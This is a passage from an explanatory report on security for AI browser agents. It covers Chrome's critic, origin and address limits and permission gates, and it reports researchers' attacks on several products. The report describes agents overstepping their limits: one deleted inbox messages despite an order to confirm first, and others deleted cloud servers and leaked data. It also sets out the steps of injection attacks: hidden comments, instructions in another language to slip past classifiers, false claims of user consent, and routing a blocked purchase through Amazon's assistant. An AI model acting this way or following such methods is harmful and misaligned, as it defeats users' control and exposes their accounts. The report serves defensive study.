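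The critic runs after the planner has chosen an action. It receives metadata about the action and decides whether the action serves the user's goal. If it vetoes the action, it sends feedback to the planner, which can try something else. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user.

This feedback helps the planner correct an ordinary mistake, but it also gives a planner redirected by an injection a chance to present the harmful step in a form the critic is more likely to approve. A low limit on retries would reduce this risk, but Parker does not say how many Chrome allows. He also does not say how often the critic vetoes harmless actions. As with classifiers, even a low error rate would add up over a long task.

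### Limits on origins and addresses

The critic checks each action separately, while Agent Origin Sets, Chrome's limits on which sites the agent may use, apply to the whole task. The planner proposes origins, and a gating function decides which are relevant. Like the critic, the gating function receives no untrusted web content.

In the full design, Chrome keeps a list of read-only origins, whose pages the agent may read, and a list of read-writable origins, where it may also click and type. The agent can also use pages the user has explicitly shared, but those pages can't add origins to either list without the gating function's approval. For tools outside the web, Chrome similarly separates calls that read from calls that write and checks that each is appropriate.

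These limits are looser than the same-origin policy. An agent can copy a recipe from one site to a grocer's site if both origins are on its lists. If the user's bank is on neither list, a hijacked agent can't read the balance there and so can't leak it.

The same rule applies to frames within a page. If a frame, such as an advertisement beside a recipe, comes from an origin that is not on the lists, Chrome still shows it to the user but does not send its contents to the planner model.

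A variant of the critic checks each move to a new origin before Chrome adds that origin to the readable set, whether the move comes from the planner or from a page trying to redirect the agent.

A web address needs a separate check because visiting it can leak data. Anything after the question mark in an address goes to the site's server, so an attacker could use an injection to tell the planner to add the user's phone number there and open the link. Chrome therefore restricts addresses written by the model to known, public ones. An address containing a particular user's phone number should not be among them.

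This check follows a fixed rule, so no wording on a page can cause an exception. Its protection is incomplete, though. If an attacker's site had 1,000 known pages, the agent's choice of which one to open could in principle reveal a three-digit number, and two visits could reveal a six-digit code. The attacker would first have to get the site past the gating function.

### What Google has switched on since

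Parker wrote in December 2025 that the first version of Google's origin limits tracked only the read-writable set. He did not explain how that version handled sites the agent only needed to read. Chrome might have added them to the read-writable set, which would also have let the agent type there, or it might have let the agent read them without a check.

An outside test soon afterwards suggests that Chrome was not yet withholding frames. For *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven products in late January and early February 2026. They built pages containing frames from other origins and asked each agent about them, and Gemini in Chrome reported what the frames contained. Most of the questions were requests for summaries, which Chrome's assistant can answer without starting auto browse, so the result is weaker evidence about auto browse itself.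 But the paper also lists auto browse among the agents that met the conditions for stealing data across origins if an injection succeeded.

The source code of Chromium (2025), the open-source project behind Chrome, shows some of the later progress. In a revision from no later than June 2026, the general checks on moving between origins were on by default, but the option to confirm every move to a new origin was off. The code was also set to hide frames from other sites in screenshots, but the screenshot method that used this setting was off. Google can override these defaults for some or all users, so a particular person's browser may behave differently.

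Google's own statements have been less specific. In January 2026, Bawa hoped to share more details as Google rolled out the protections (*Q4 2025 Summary from Chrome Security*, 2026). In April, Bawa reported that the team was adjusting the protections to real use of auto browse and had built more sets of attacks to test them (*Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security*, 2026). Berschadski wrote in August that Chrome limits agents to origins "strictly relevant to the immediate task", but did not distinguish between origins an agent may read and those it may act on. None of these statements establishes whether the read-only set is in use.

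### Other browsers

The products that Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested differed in which frames they read. Comet, Anthropic's Claude extension and Atlas in agent mode read frames from other origins. Brave's assistant, Copilot in Edge, Firefox's AI mode and Atlas outside agent mode read no frames, not even those from the page's own origin.

Brave's, Edge's and Firefox's assistants also did not click or type on pages at the time, so withholding frames did little to limit them. Edge's Copilot freely read several tabs from different origins, whereas users of Brave, Chrome and the Claude extension had to include such tabs explicitly.

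A browser's refusal to supply content is stronger than a model's refusal to use it, because an injection can override the model's refusal but not the browser's. Firefox's limit was clearly in the browser, because when the user clicked a button to summarise the page, Firefox composed a request containing only the text of the outer page. For some other products, Roesner and Kohlbrenner could not tell whether the browser or the model had refused.

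Anthropic also blocks its extension from some sensitive sites, such as banks. A fixed block list requires no judgement about relevance, but it doesn't protect sites missing from it, and it stops the agent from helping with legitimate banking tasks.

In early 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner observed that most makers seemed to concentrate on preventing injections, while Google had discussed its wider architecture. Microsoft announced the agent in Edge for Business after that, and other makers may have added protections since.

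### A grocery task with three injections

Suppose a user has a recipe open and asks the agent to put the ingredients in a basket at their usual online grocer. Under Chrome's full design, the gating function lets the agent read both sites but act only on the grocer's. The planner reads the ingredients, opens the grocer's site and searches for each item. The critic checks every action, and the agent stops before payment.

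Suppose a stranger posts a prompt injection in a comment under the recipe. The agent reads the comment because it belongs to the recipe site's origin. If the stranger had put the injection in an advertisement instead, Chrome would have withheld the ad's frame from the planner.

| Layer | "Open the user's webmail" | "Add a gift card to the basket" | "Choose this brand of lentils" |
|---|---|---|---|
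| Origin limits | Can stop it, because the task does not need webmail | Cannot stop it, because the agent may already act on the grocer's site | Cannot stop it, for the same reason |
| URL check | No help, because the webmail address is public | Not involved | Not involved |
| User Alignment Critic | Can veto opening webmail | Can veto it if the metadata identifies the product | Has little reason to veto it |
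| Stop before payment | Comes too late | The user may notice the gift card | The user may see nothing wrong |

The injection about webmail is the easiest to stop because it sends the agent to a site the task does not require. If the user had also asked the agent to email the shopping list to a friend, though, the webmail site would be allowed, and the critic would have to distinguish the requested email from an unwanted one.

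The gift card is harder to stop, because the user asked the agent to add things to a basket. The critic needs information about which product the agent is adding. Even then, it can't compare the product with the recipe, because it has no access to the page, but it can still detect that a gift card is not an ingredient. An attacker would be more likely to succeed with an expensive packet of saffron, since some soups contain saffron.

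The instruction about the brand gets past the critic most easily because it doesn't conflict with the user's request. The user needs lentils, which the grocer sells, and has left the choice of brand to the agent. Recipe writers also recommend brands for honest reasons, so a critic that blocked all such influence would often block useful advice. Only a measure that examines the text, such as a classifier or the planner's own training, has much chance of catching this injection. Each user might lose only a little money, but a seller whose comment influenced thousands of orders could gain a lot.

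### Whether metadata can carry an attack

According to Parker, the critic "cannot be poisoned directly from the web" because it is isolated. It could still be poisoned indirectly, because the metadata it receives describes an action chosen by a planner that has read the page. The size of this risk depends on what the metadata contains, and Parker does not list the fields.

If the critic receives only the information that the agent is about to click a button on the grocer's site, it can't tell whether the click is for lentils or a gift card. Foerster and colleagues had the same difficulty with policies for clicks. If Chrome also supplies the button's label or the product's name, the critic can make a better decision, but its input then includes words from the page, which the grocer or an outside seller may have written. If the metadata includes text that the agent is about to type, an injection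 may have determined that text.

Under Willison's rule for the dual-LLM pattern, the privileged model must never receive unfiltered output from a model that has read untrusted text. He made an exception for fixed categories, which would cover an action type such as "click" or the name of an approved origin, but not a product name or the body of a message.

Chrome could shorten or clean these fields, which would be consistent with Parker's statement that the critic sees no "unfiltered" web content. A product name gives an attacker much less room to persuade the critic than a whole page does. An attacker who deceives the critic also gets only an approval, since the critic can't propose actions. Restricting what the critic sees is still sensible, given how attackers defeated DeAction, the action checker in the University of Utah tests, which received a full screenshot. But the restriction limits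 the attack without ruling it out, and the critic has to be less isolated when it needs to know more about an action.

### Judging relevance without the page

The gating function has a similar difficulty when a request is vague. In the grocery task, the relevant origins are clear from the start because the user has named the grocer and has the recipe open. But if the user asks for the cheapest place to buy a certain pan, almost any shop could be relevant, including a fraudulent one with a suitable name.

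Sometimes only the page shows which site the task requires. For example, a recipe might call for a spice mix and link to the small shop that sells it. A gating function that has not read the recipe can't tell why the agent needs an unfamiliar shop that the user never mentioned. Blocking the shop would leave the agent without an ingredient, but if the function allows such shops, an attacker could add a link to a fake one and have it allowed too. Letting the function read the recipe would help it decide, but would also expose it to any injection there.

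The problem is worst when the user lets a page define the task, for example by asking the agent to do whatever a colleague's email requests. Foerster and colleagues identify such tasks as a fundamental limitation of the dual-LLM designs, because the steps come from text that the trusted model must not read.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner raise the same doubt about Chrome, saying it is unclear how Google determines relevance or how well the method withstands malicious input. A browser could instead ask the user about each new origin, but the user may have no more information about the unfamiliar shop than the gating function has.

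### One origin with many authors

Origin limits treat all content from an origin alike, but a recipe and the comments below it can share an origin even when very different people wrote them. The gating function may correctly classify the recipe site as relevant and still admit the comment with the injection. Parker lists user reviews among the places where injections can appear, and says that Google's automated tests prioritize content posted by users and content delivered through advertisements.

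Webmail, social networks and shared documents have this problem on nearly every page. Iqbal found that browsers also often treat material added by outside scripts as if it came from the site's owner.

Stolen data can also end up on an approved origin, as it did on Reddit when a user asked Comet for a summary. Chrome's full design should defend against such an attack in two ways, by keeping the agent out of the user's email and Perplexity account, which it doesn't need for the summary, and by making Reddit read-only so the agent can't post there. A version with only a read-writable set might lack the second defence. Neither version could make Reddit read-only if the user had asked the agent to reply to a comment.

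Chrome could divide an origin further, for example by letting the agent read a recipe but not the comments, but it would need a way to identify who wrote each piece of text. Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommend that future browsers reliably record the source of everything an agent reads and run separate agents for separate origins. Neither measure would be enough for a page that mixes its owner's text with strangers' text, unless the owner marked which was which.

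### Tools that sites offer to agents

Google is testing WebMCP (Web Model Context Protocol), which lets site owners do some of this marking. A site can offer tools to an agent, so that the agent does not have to work out which buttons to click. The grocer might offer a tool for adding products to the basket, with a name, a description and fields for the product and quantity. The agent fills in the fields and the site returns a result.

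Chromium's *Ready for Developer Testing* lists a developer trial planned for Chrome 146 on desktop computers. As of October 2026, Chrome (2026) was inviting sites to join an origin trial (a limited test on real websites) starting with Chrome 149.

Such tools could make the critic's work easier, because a request to add one gift card to the basket describes the action more clearly than a click does. CaMeL's policies also need tools with clear meanings. But the site's owner both writes the tool's description and decides what the tool does. A dishonest owner could name a tool as if it only checked a price when it actually places an order, and a critic that judged the call by its name would have no reason to veto it.

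Chrome's guidance for agent developers (2026) describes two routes of attack. In a malicious manifest, a site's owner hides instructions to the agent in a tool's name, parameters or description, which the agent reads before it uses any tool. In a contaminated output, the site's owner is honest but the tool returns a stranger's text, such as when the grocer's review tool returns a review that contains an injection. Huang (2025) had described the same two routes for Microsoft in November 2025, in *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP*.

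Restricting an agent to relevant origins, as the guidance recommends, helps more against malicious manifests than against contaminated outputs, because an attacker's own site first has to get onto the list, while the grocer's site is already there. For outputs, the guidance recommends a classifier that returns an error when it detects an injection, and a limit on the length of replies. It also recommends marking tool output as untrusted, either by putting tags around it or by converting it to Base64, an encoding that prevents an attacker from imitating the closing tag. Base64 uses about a third more tokens, and the model still has to decode and read the text, so an injection may succeed anyway.

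The guidance also recommends a critic that compares the user's request with the tool's function name and arguments. A malicious manifest can put instructions in the function name, so they could reach the critic as well as the planner. Chrome (2026), in separate advice to site owners, recommends names of no more than 30 characters, which would leave little room for an injection. An attacker has no reason to follow this advice, so an agent would need to enforce the limit itself.

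Site owners can add three hints to their tools. One marks the output as untrusted, which would let the grocer distinguish customers' reviews from its own product information even though both come from the same origin. Another marks consequential actions, such as booking travel or transferring money, so that the agent or browser can ask for confirmation.

The remaining hint marks a tool as read-only, and it is the easiest to abuse. Under the guidance, agent developers should assume that a tool changes something unless its description or hint clearly states otherwise. A dishonest owner could therefore label a purchase tool as read-only to avoid a confirmation. An agent could ignore the label on sites it has no reason to trust, but it would then interrupt users more often for tools that are in fact read-only.

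## Permission gates: when the agent must stop and ask

A permission gate is a point where the agent must stop until the user approves the next step or takes over. Fox News makes the usual argument for gates in its advice to AI browser users, saying that confirmation "gives you a moment to spot suspicious behavior". This works only if something triggers the gate before the harmful step and the user then refuses.

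### What triggers a gate

Some of Chrome's gates follow a fixed rule. According to Parker, the agent must ask before it opens any site on a list of sensitive sites, such as those for banking or personal medical information. It must also ask before it signs in to a site with Google's password manager.

Purchases, payments and messages are harder to list in advance, because almost any site can have a button that buys or sends something. A model therefore has to judge whether the next step is consequential. Parker says only that the agent "will try to pause" before such a step, and will then either get permission or ask the user to complete it.

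A fixed rule misses any site that is not on its list, such as a small credit union's. But text on a page cannot change the list, and Google can add a missing site for everyone.

A model can recognise a payment button on a site that nobody listed, but it can also miss one, possibly because of how the page is worded. An attacker can keep rewording the page until the model no longer recognises the payment step. Researchers have also got a purchase past a gate by routing it through Amazon's shopping assistant.

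A gate is weakest when it is only an instruction to the model. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to.

A permission gate on sign-in protects the user's password more than the account. Chrome's planner has no direct access to stored passwords, so a hijacked planner can't copy one into a web form. But once the user approves the sign-in, the planner can use the account. If the user is already signed in, the agent doesn't need the password manager, so this gate never appears.

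Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* describes a similar arrangement with the password manager 1Password, which fills in logins and one-time codes without showing them to Claude. Neither arrangement would stop an agent from reading a code in an open inbox, as Comet did in Brave's demonstration.

A restricted mode removes some of the agent's abilities for a whole session, so the user has nothing to approve. OpenAI offers logged-out browsing, where the agent can't access the user's accounts on the sites it visits. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode limits ChatGPT's connections to outside systems, which gives an injection fewer ways to send data out. Anthropic recommends using its extension in a separate browser profile without access to banking, healthcare or government accounts, much like logging out of them. These restrictions hold even if an injection completely controls the planner, but they also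 rule out many of the tasks people want an agent to do.

### The gates in Chrome and in Claude's extension

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three permission modes for its Chrome extension. In manual mode, Claude asks before each action. In the older side panel, it instead presents a plan listing the websites it will use, and after the user approves the plan, it asks again only for other sites and sensitive steps. In automatic mode, Claude checks each action for safety, blocks those it considers unsafe and asks the user when necessary. In the third mode, "Skip all approvals", Claude acts without asking the user or checking whether its actions are safe.

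The table compares Google's account of Chrome from December 2025 with Anthropic's guidance from August and November 2026.

| Step | Auto browse in Chrome | Claude in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a bank's site | Asks, using a fixed list that also covers medical sites | Asks |
| Signing in with a saved password | Asks | 1Password can fill in the login |
| Paying for something | Tries to pause, for approval or for the user to finish | Prohibited |
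| Sending a message | Tries to pause | Asks in manual mode; in automatic mode, depends on the safety check |
| Downloading a file | Not listed separately | Asks, even on sites the user always allows |
| Giving a program access to an account | Not listed separately | Asks |
| What one approval covers | Not specified | One action, one site or, in the older side panel, a plan |

Anthropic has moved some decisions away from the user. Neowin's *Claude for Chrome can take actions on your behalf within the browser* reported that in the extension's first research preview, Claude asked before publishing, purchasing or sharing personal data, and users had to opt in to a more autonomous mode. Anthropic now prohibits purchases and makes automatic approval the default in the newer side panel. The extension used to refuse to open banking sites but now asks first.

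The automatic check has access to the latest screenshot, which may contain the attacker's text, so it shares a weakness with DeAction, the action checker in the University of Utah tests. If Claude is repeatedly blocked, it goes back to asking the user about every step. The user then gets the most prompts in the sessions where an injection is most likely.

Anthropic describes its strictest rules inconsistently. It says that Claude does not pause in "Skip" mode, but also that Claude needs explicit permission in every mode to grant authorisations or enter sensitive information. It also lists completing instructions from emails or web content as prohibited. No fixed rule can reliably recognise such instructions, so this prohibition depends at least partly on the model's ability to resist injection. Administrators shouldn't assume that everything described as prohibited is technically impossible.

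Gates also differ in what they show the user. In Google's example of a T-shirt purchase, a panel lists the steps the agent has taken and offers a "Take over task" button. A user who takes over can check the goods, the price and the delivery address on the shop's own page. A yes-or-no prompt shows only the information the browser includes in it.

Approving a whole site can permit far more than the user had in mind. A user might let Claude act freely on a webmail site just so that it can file old newsletters, but the approval also covers other actions there. Anthropic excludes a few actions from this approval, including downloads and granting access. It recommends the option only for sites the user completely trusts, though even a trustworthy webmail site displays messages from strangers.

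Yan mentions a system called ConLeash, which makes reusable approvals narrower by limiting each one to a specified tool and range of arguments. For example, a user could allow an agent to move messages to one folder without also allowing it to send them. Like CaMeL's policies, this approach works better for tools with clear meanings than for clicks.

### Google's proposal for other companies' agents

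In November 2026, Google's engineers proposed that the browser should restrict agents that control it from outside. Europa Press' *Google propone un sistema de permisos en Chrome para restringir las acciones* (2026) explains that the proposal extends WebDriver BiDi, a protocol that developers originally used to test software automatically. The protocol assumes complete trust between the browser and the program controlling it. That suits a developer testing their own website, but an agent that connects the same way gets almost unlimited control without user supervision.

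Under the proposal, an agent would start a "restricted session" with only default permissions and would have to request any others. An access list would specify which origins it may visit, which commands it may send and which browser events it may receive. The permissions could apply generally or only to certain tabs. Chrome could also mark the tabs that an agent is operating and let the user pause it, stop it or revoke a permission.

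TecnoAndroid's *Chrome studia permessi per agenti AI* gives the example of an agent that may read a page but not click or type on it. Another agent could browse a shop but not move to an outside payment site. Because the browser would enforce these limits, they would still apply if an injection caused the agent to treat a forbidden action as permitted.

The proposal is for agents that connect through WebDriver BiDi, so it would not automatically cover auto browse, which already has its own gates, or an agent that works as an extension. Infobae's *Google prepara nuevas restricciones para frenar a los agentes de IA* (2026) reports that Google intends to build a prototype but has announced no date for Chrome. The mechanism was therefore not yet protecting users when the proposal appeared. Google hopes that other browsers will be able to use it too.

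The access list would also not remove the need for judgement, because permission to click on a page would cover both a button that opens the next page and one that deletes the user's data. Infobae adds that Google has not decided how the browser would ask for permission or how finely users could divide it. A prompt for every button would give users precise control but interrupt them very often.

### Whether people refuse the bad action

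Yan tested how well ordinary users control an agent that goes beyond its task. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised the same simulated day of 18 agent actions, 7 of them outside the assigned task. Yan assigned each participant to one of three systems. In the first, people approved or rejected every action. In the second, a model reviewed the actions. In the third, people set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

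The standing rules gave the weakest protection. They blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action (95 per cent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than the model's review (3.2 to 25.8). People had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. A person had approved 133 of the 148 actions outside the task that went ahead under the standing rules.

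The absolute rates are more worrying than the differences. The 140 rules imply 35 participants in that group, who together faced 245 actions outside the task and let through about 60 per cent of them. By the same calculation, people who were prompted before every action still let through about 40 per cent, and the model let through about 46 per cent.

Chrome's gates ask only about certain kinds of consequential step, so they resemble the standing rules more than approval of every action. That resemblance does not show that they are worse than constant prompting, because the three systems differed in several ways at once and Yan does not isolate the cause of the result. People in the third group also saw fewer prompts, an average of 10.9 compared with 18, but they did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent setting the rules.

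Yan's study is good evidence that approval is an unreliable check, but it does not show how often people would approve an action caused by an injection. The simulated agent overreached without an injection, and participants may have approved some extra actions because they seemed helpful. Participants had no real money or messages at stake. Unwanted actions were far more common than they would be in normal use, at 7 out of 18. A person who has approved hundreds of harmless steps might pay less attention to the next one, though an unusual request might stand out more.

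Research on software practitioners who use agents suggests that permission prompts become less effective with repetition. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) concludes that repeated approval may reflect "habit, fatigue, or a need to keep moving" instead of growing trust. A browser that treats repeated approvals as evidence of what the user wants, and stops asking, could therefore be relying on approvals the user gave out of fatigue.

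*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. The user's review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, in some cases to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not give enough information, for example because it showed a command whose effects were hidden in another file. Some reports involved both. These counts cover only reported problems, so they don't show how often approval fails overall. A prompt that asks the user to approve a click on "Continue" in a browser can be just as uninformative as one that shows a command.

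*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes the resulting trade-off, in which asking less often reduces fatigue but lets more actions through unseen. The paper found only one approach that was claimed to combine low fatigue with high security, which was to screen actions for risk and ask only about the dangerous ones. It reported in May 2026 that no product had adopted this approach. Claude's automatic mode now looks much like it, but the approach's success depends on the screening model, and a user who is rarely asked has less practice at spotting a bad request.

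A person who takes over from the agent may also decide badly. *SusBench* (2025) tested people and agents on websites with added dark patterns, which are designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make. The 29 human participants avoided 67.5 per cent of them, and the best agent avoided 68.3 per cent. The participants were doing the tasks themselves, so they had more reason to look at the page than someone who returns to finish a payment for an agent.

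Human review has worked well under other conditions. In *VerificAgent* (2025), researchers tried 60 times to get harmful rules into the memory of an agent that operates a computer. Thirteen got past two automated checks, and human reviewers found and removed them all. The number is small, and the reviewers had an important advantage because they read the rules themselves during a routine check for harmful ones. A browser user at a permission gate usually sees only the action that an injection has produced.

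### A truthful prompt that leaves out the cause

Suppose a user is running late and asks an agent to tell the owner of a holiday flat. A stranger has posted a prompt injection in the guest reviews that makes the agent try to send the booking details to the stranger's address. Before the agent can send them, the browser asks the user to approve sending the booking details to that address.

This prompt is accurate, and the gate has worked as intended. But the user asked for a message about the booking and has no reason to know the owner's address, so the request looks normal. To spot the problem, the user would need to know that the address came from a guest review, not the booking.

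*Reframing LLM Agent Security* says that users are "essentially guessing" when a prompt gives no context. More context about the action would not solve this problem on its own, because a user might still approve an email after seeing the full message, the recipient and a warning that sending it can't be undone. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends showing whether an action is recoverable, which would encourage people to take more care with deletions and payments. It would probably help less with emails, which people send all day even though they can't be undone.

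An explanation from the planner would be unreliable, because a planner that has followed an injection may repeat an excuse supplied in the injection. The browser would have to produce the explanation from its own records of where the agent read the address. CaMeL keeps such records for each value, whereas Chrome's published design tracks origins, and the owner's listing and the reviews may share an origin. More simply, the browser could follow a fixed rule and point out that the user has never written to this address before, but it would then also warn about every honest new contact.

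The gate is more useful when the injected action has nothing to do with the task. If the same review made the agent buy a gift card, even a brief prompt would probably surprise the user. But Chrome's critic is also most likely to veto unrelated actions, so the prompts that reach the user will tend to be for actions that plausibly fit the task.

### When the agent answers someone else's prompt

Websites have their own permission gates. When an outside program requests access to a person's email or files, the service that holds them shows a consent page naming the program and the access requested. The service assumes that whoever presses "approve" is the account's owner, but in a signed-in browser an agent can press the button instead.

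Undefended agents in Hossen's experiment did this whenever a planted note instructed them to. The service issued its permission request correctly, but the request never reached the user.

To protect the user, the browser has to ask for permission itself before the agent accepts a website's consent page. Anthropic requires explicit permission for "granting authorizations", which covers this case directly. Google's description of Chrome doesn't mention consent pages, though they could count as "other consequential actions". Both products still need a way to detect that clicking an ordinary-looking button will grant access.

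Browsers could handle part of this with a fixed rule. A browser could refuse to let any agent click on the consent pages of the large email and storage services, which are at known addresses. It could also keep agents from clicking on its own prompts about the camera, location or notifications, which it can always identify because it draws them. It could more easily miss a small service's consent page or a pop-up that resembles a routine notice. In the University of Utah tests, rewritten pop-ups often got agents to grant permission even with DeAction in place.

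Even a gate that recognises the consent page has to show the user the right information. If it asks only whether the agent may click "Continue", it doesn't tell the user what access they would be granting. Handing over the tab would let the user see that someone is requesting access and read the service's own description of it. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents generally look for another way to finish after a denial, so the browser should treat a refusal of access as applying to the rest of the task.

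### Work logs and company data rules

Chrome's agent lists each step in a work log as it happens, and the user can pause or stop the task from there. The log doesn't require the user to approve anything. It helps a user who is watching, but people use agents partly so that they can do something else. In TechRadar's *I tried the new Claude in Chrome extension*, the reviewer worried that Claude might log him in to an account without his knowing, because he wasn't watching the whole time.

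A hijacked agent often finishes the user's task too, as it did in the BrowseSafe-Adapt tests, so the user may have no reason to open the log afterwards, even though it might contain the unwanted message. A record of the pages opened and buttons clicked is better evidence of what happened than the agent's own account of its reasons, which an injection can influence.

Software can search such records on people's behalf. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) studies detectors that score the record of each finished session and send suspicious ones to an analyst. The paper treats this as an audit because the agent has already acted by the time its session is flagged. The analyst can't recall a stolen document, but can cancel a program's access or change a password before the attacker does more. The study assumes an attacker who does not adapt to the detector,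 so its results don't show how well detectors work against one who does.

Companies can also block some transfers as they happen. Berschadski describes data-loss rules in Chrome Enterprise Premium, a paid product, that inspect the data an agent moves and can stop it from sending personal or financial information to public language models. The browser also applies an employee's access limits to the agent, so the agent can't export data that the employee can't. Neither control depends on the planner's judgement or on an employee reading a prompt.

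These rules protect data that the company has identified as sensitive, and they apply regardless of why the agent is moving it. If an employee is allowed to send customer records to a supplier, a hijacked agent working for that employee may be able to send them too. The rules also do little to prevent unwanted purchases or biased recommendations, which need not involve restricted data. Berschadski, who manages Google's enterprise browser products, doesn't say how many injected transfers the rules stop.

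Allowlists are stricter than permission prompts. Administrators of Claude in Chrome can restrict it to approved sites, and Anthropic recommends this for organisations that handle sensitive data. If an organisation has enabled the settings for US health-privacy law, the extension is off by default. Once someone turns it on, it can't open any site until an account owner allows specific sites or changes the default. Home users have no administrator to set an allowlist, so they would have to rely on the prompts or set up a separate browser profile themselves.

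## What researchers did to the browsers people use

Most of the attack rates above come from simplified agents or imitation websites. During 2026, several groups attacked the products themselves, with whatever classifiers, site limits and permission gates the makers had built in. Outside tests like these provide safety evidence that can otherwise be missing. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, gave Comet its highest autonomy rating but found no published safety evaluation of its agent, no third-party testing and no benchmark results.

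The broadest set of attacks came from Zenity, a company that sells security products for AI agents. Its researchers attacked Atlas, Comet, Gemini in Chrome, Copilot in Edge and Anthropic's Claude extension, and presented the attacks on 5 August at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam* reports more than 20 security issues in total.

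Zenity calls the attacks "zero-click" because the user gives the agent an ordinary task and does nothing more. Zenity's overview of the findings, *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, doesn't give browser versions or the number of attempts for any attack.

### Messages to every WhatsApp contact

Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* describes an attack that began with a comment under a post on X. A user reading the thread asked Atlas to sign them up for a newsletter. The comment directed Atlas to the attacker's website, which presented the rest of the attack as steps in the sign-up. Atlas opened WhatsApp Web, where the user was signed in, read the contact list and sent everyone on it a phishing message from the user's account.

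The attack got past four protections, each of which failed for a different reason. The first was a classifier that looked for malicious pages. It rejected the researchers' first, crude version of the attack, which had worked against Comet. But it checked only the part of the page on screen at one time, so it never processed the whole attack at once. Perplexity's published detector also scores long pages in pieces, which could give it a similar weakness.

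A second classifier looked for prompt injections. It caught the instructions in English and missed them in another language.

The third protection checked visits to sensitive sites. When it stopped the agent from opening WhatsApp Web, the researchers at first thought the address was blocked. They then found that the check assessed whether the user had wanted the visit, and that it did not apply if the agent was already on the site. The agent passed the check once the attacker's page tied the visit more closely to the user's request.

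The last was an instruction in Atlas's system prompt to ask the user before sending a message. The researchers got around it with text claiming the user had already agreed. Atlas displayed a red bar marking WhatsApp as sensitive throughout, but still sent the messages.

### The purchase that Atlas would not complete

The researchers used the same methods to get Atlas to fill a basket on Amazon and change the delivery address to the attacker's. Atlas stopped at the final purchase button, and the researchers spent a couple of days trying to get it to press it but failed every time.

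The researchers got around the block by having Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's own shopping assistant, to place the order. Rufus placed it without any injection because the request came from the customer's signed-in session.

The block covered only one way of buying, and Amazon offered another. It also came late, after Atlas had changed the delivery address without asking the user to confirm. That change is consequential too, and a confirmation prompt at that point would have shown the user an unfamiliar address before Rufus was involved.

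### Comet, local files and a password vault

Zenity published its attacks on Comet in March. According to CyberScoop's *Researchers discover suite of agentic AI browser vulnerabilities*, the attacks started with a calendar invitation. When the user asked Comet to accept it, hidden text sent the agent to the attacker's site for further instructions. The agent then browsed the folders on the user's computer, opened files and sent their contents to an outside server. An ordinary web page cannot do this, because browsers let websites access local files only with the user's explicit permission.

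The other attack used the same kind of invitation to reach 1Password, a password manager the user had already unlocked in the browser. The agent took over the whole account and locked the user out, while the user's requested task appeared to finish normally. SC Media (2026), reporting from Black Hat, adds that the agent changed the master password and obtained the account's secret recovery key.

Keeping passwords out of the model's input was no help here, because the agent could operate the password manager as its owner would.

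Perplexity responded by blocking the agent from local files. Zenity bypassed the block twice by writing a file's address in a form that the filter did not recognise. A browser has several ways to open a file, and each fix had blocked only the one that Zenity had reported. Allowing only the addresses of ordinary websites would leave fewer gaps than listing the forbidden ones.

### Claude's extension and scripts in open pages

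Claude's extension can run JavaScript inside any page the user has open. Roesner and Kohlbrenner confirmed this in early 2026 by asking it to change the background colour of a page and of a frame from another origin. They considered running JavaScript the most dangerous ability an agent could have, since a script inside a page can do anything the page can. None of the other six products they tested would run scripts this way.

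They had no working injection for Claude, and it refused when they simply told it to follow a page's instructions. Zenity had a working injection and had started reporting its findings to Anthropic in December 2025.

In Zenity's attack, the user asked Claude to summarise recent emails, one of which contained invisible instructions. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* (2026) explains that the command Claude ran was short and looked harmless because the harmful code sat on an outside server. That code copied the inbox and shared every file in the user's Google Drive with the attacker. To take over the user's Slack and X accounts, the attacker started a sign-in or password reset and had the agent watch Gmail for the emailed code, much as Brave had done with Comet in 2025. Zenity's overview adds the user's Claude account to these.

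The attack also worked in the mode where Claude is supposed to ask before acting. Zenity does not say what, if anything, the user had approved. In the extension's older side panel, one approved plan can cover several websites, so a user who agreed to let Claude read Gmail may not have been asked again.

### Programs on the user's own computer

Developers often run tools on their own computers and open them in a browser at an address called localhost, which only that computer can reach. Some of these tools can execute commands or edit databases, so an agent confined to the browser can use them to affect the rest of the computer.

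Comet did not block localhost, the address for programs running on the user's own computer. Its agent used a chat program running there to give the attacker remote control of the computer. Chrome and Edge tried to block local addresses, but Zenity quickly got past both blocks. In Chrome, Gemini reached a Jupyter notebook, a tool for writing and running code, and again gave the attacker remote control. In Edge, the agent corrupted a database through its management page.

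The Chrome result appears to conflict with Google's published design, which restricts addresses written by the model to known, public ones and so should exclude localhost. The check may have been off in the version Zenity tested, or the attack may have avoided it. Zenity also does not mention the User Alignment Critic, so it is unclear from its account whether the critic was running or had approved the harmful steps.

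When Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested Edge in January and February, Copilot replied that it could not control anything on a page. The agent Zenity tested evidently could, so Zenity must have used another version or mode.

These attacks work only if a suitable tool is running on the victim's computer, so they are a serious risk for programmers and database administrators but a small one for most other people.

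### False memories

A website can also mislead an agent long after the user has left the site. Zenity used an old browser feature to plant fake entries in the browser's history, which required only one click by either the user or the agent. Agents that later read the history treated the entries as facts about the user.

In Chrome, this led Gemini to delete working servers from the user's Amazon Web Services account. Copilot in Edge leaked the user's browsing history, and Atlas gave the attacker access to a private code repository on GitHub. The entries remain in the history until the user clears it, which few people do.

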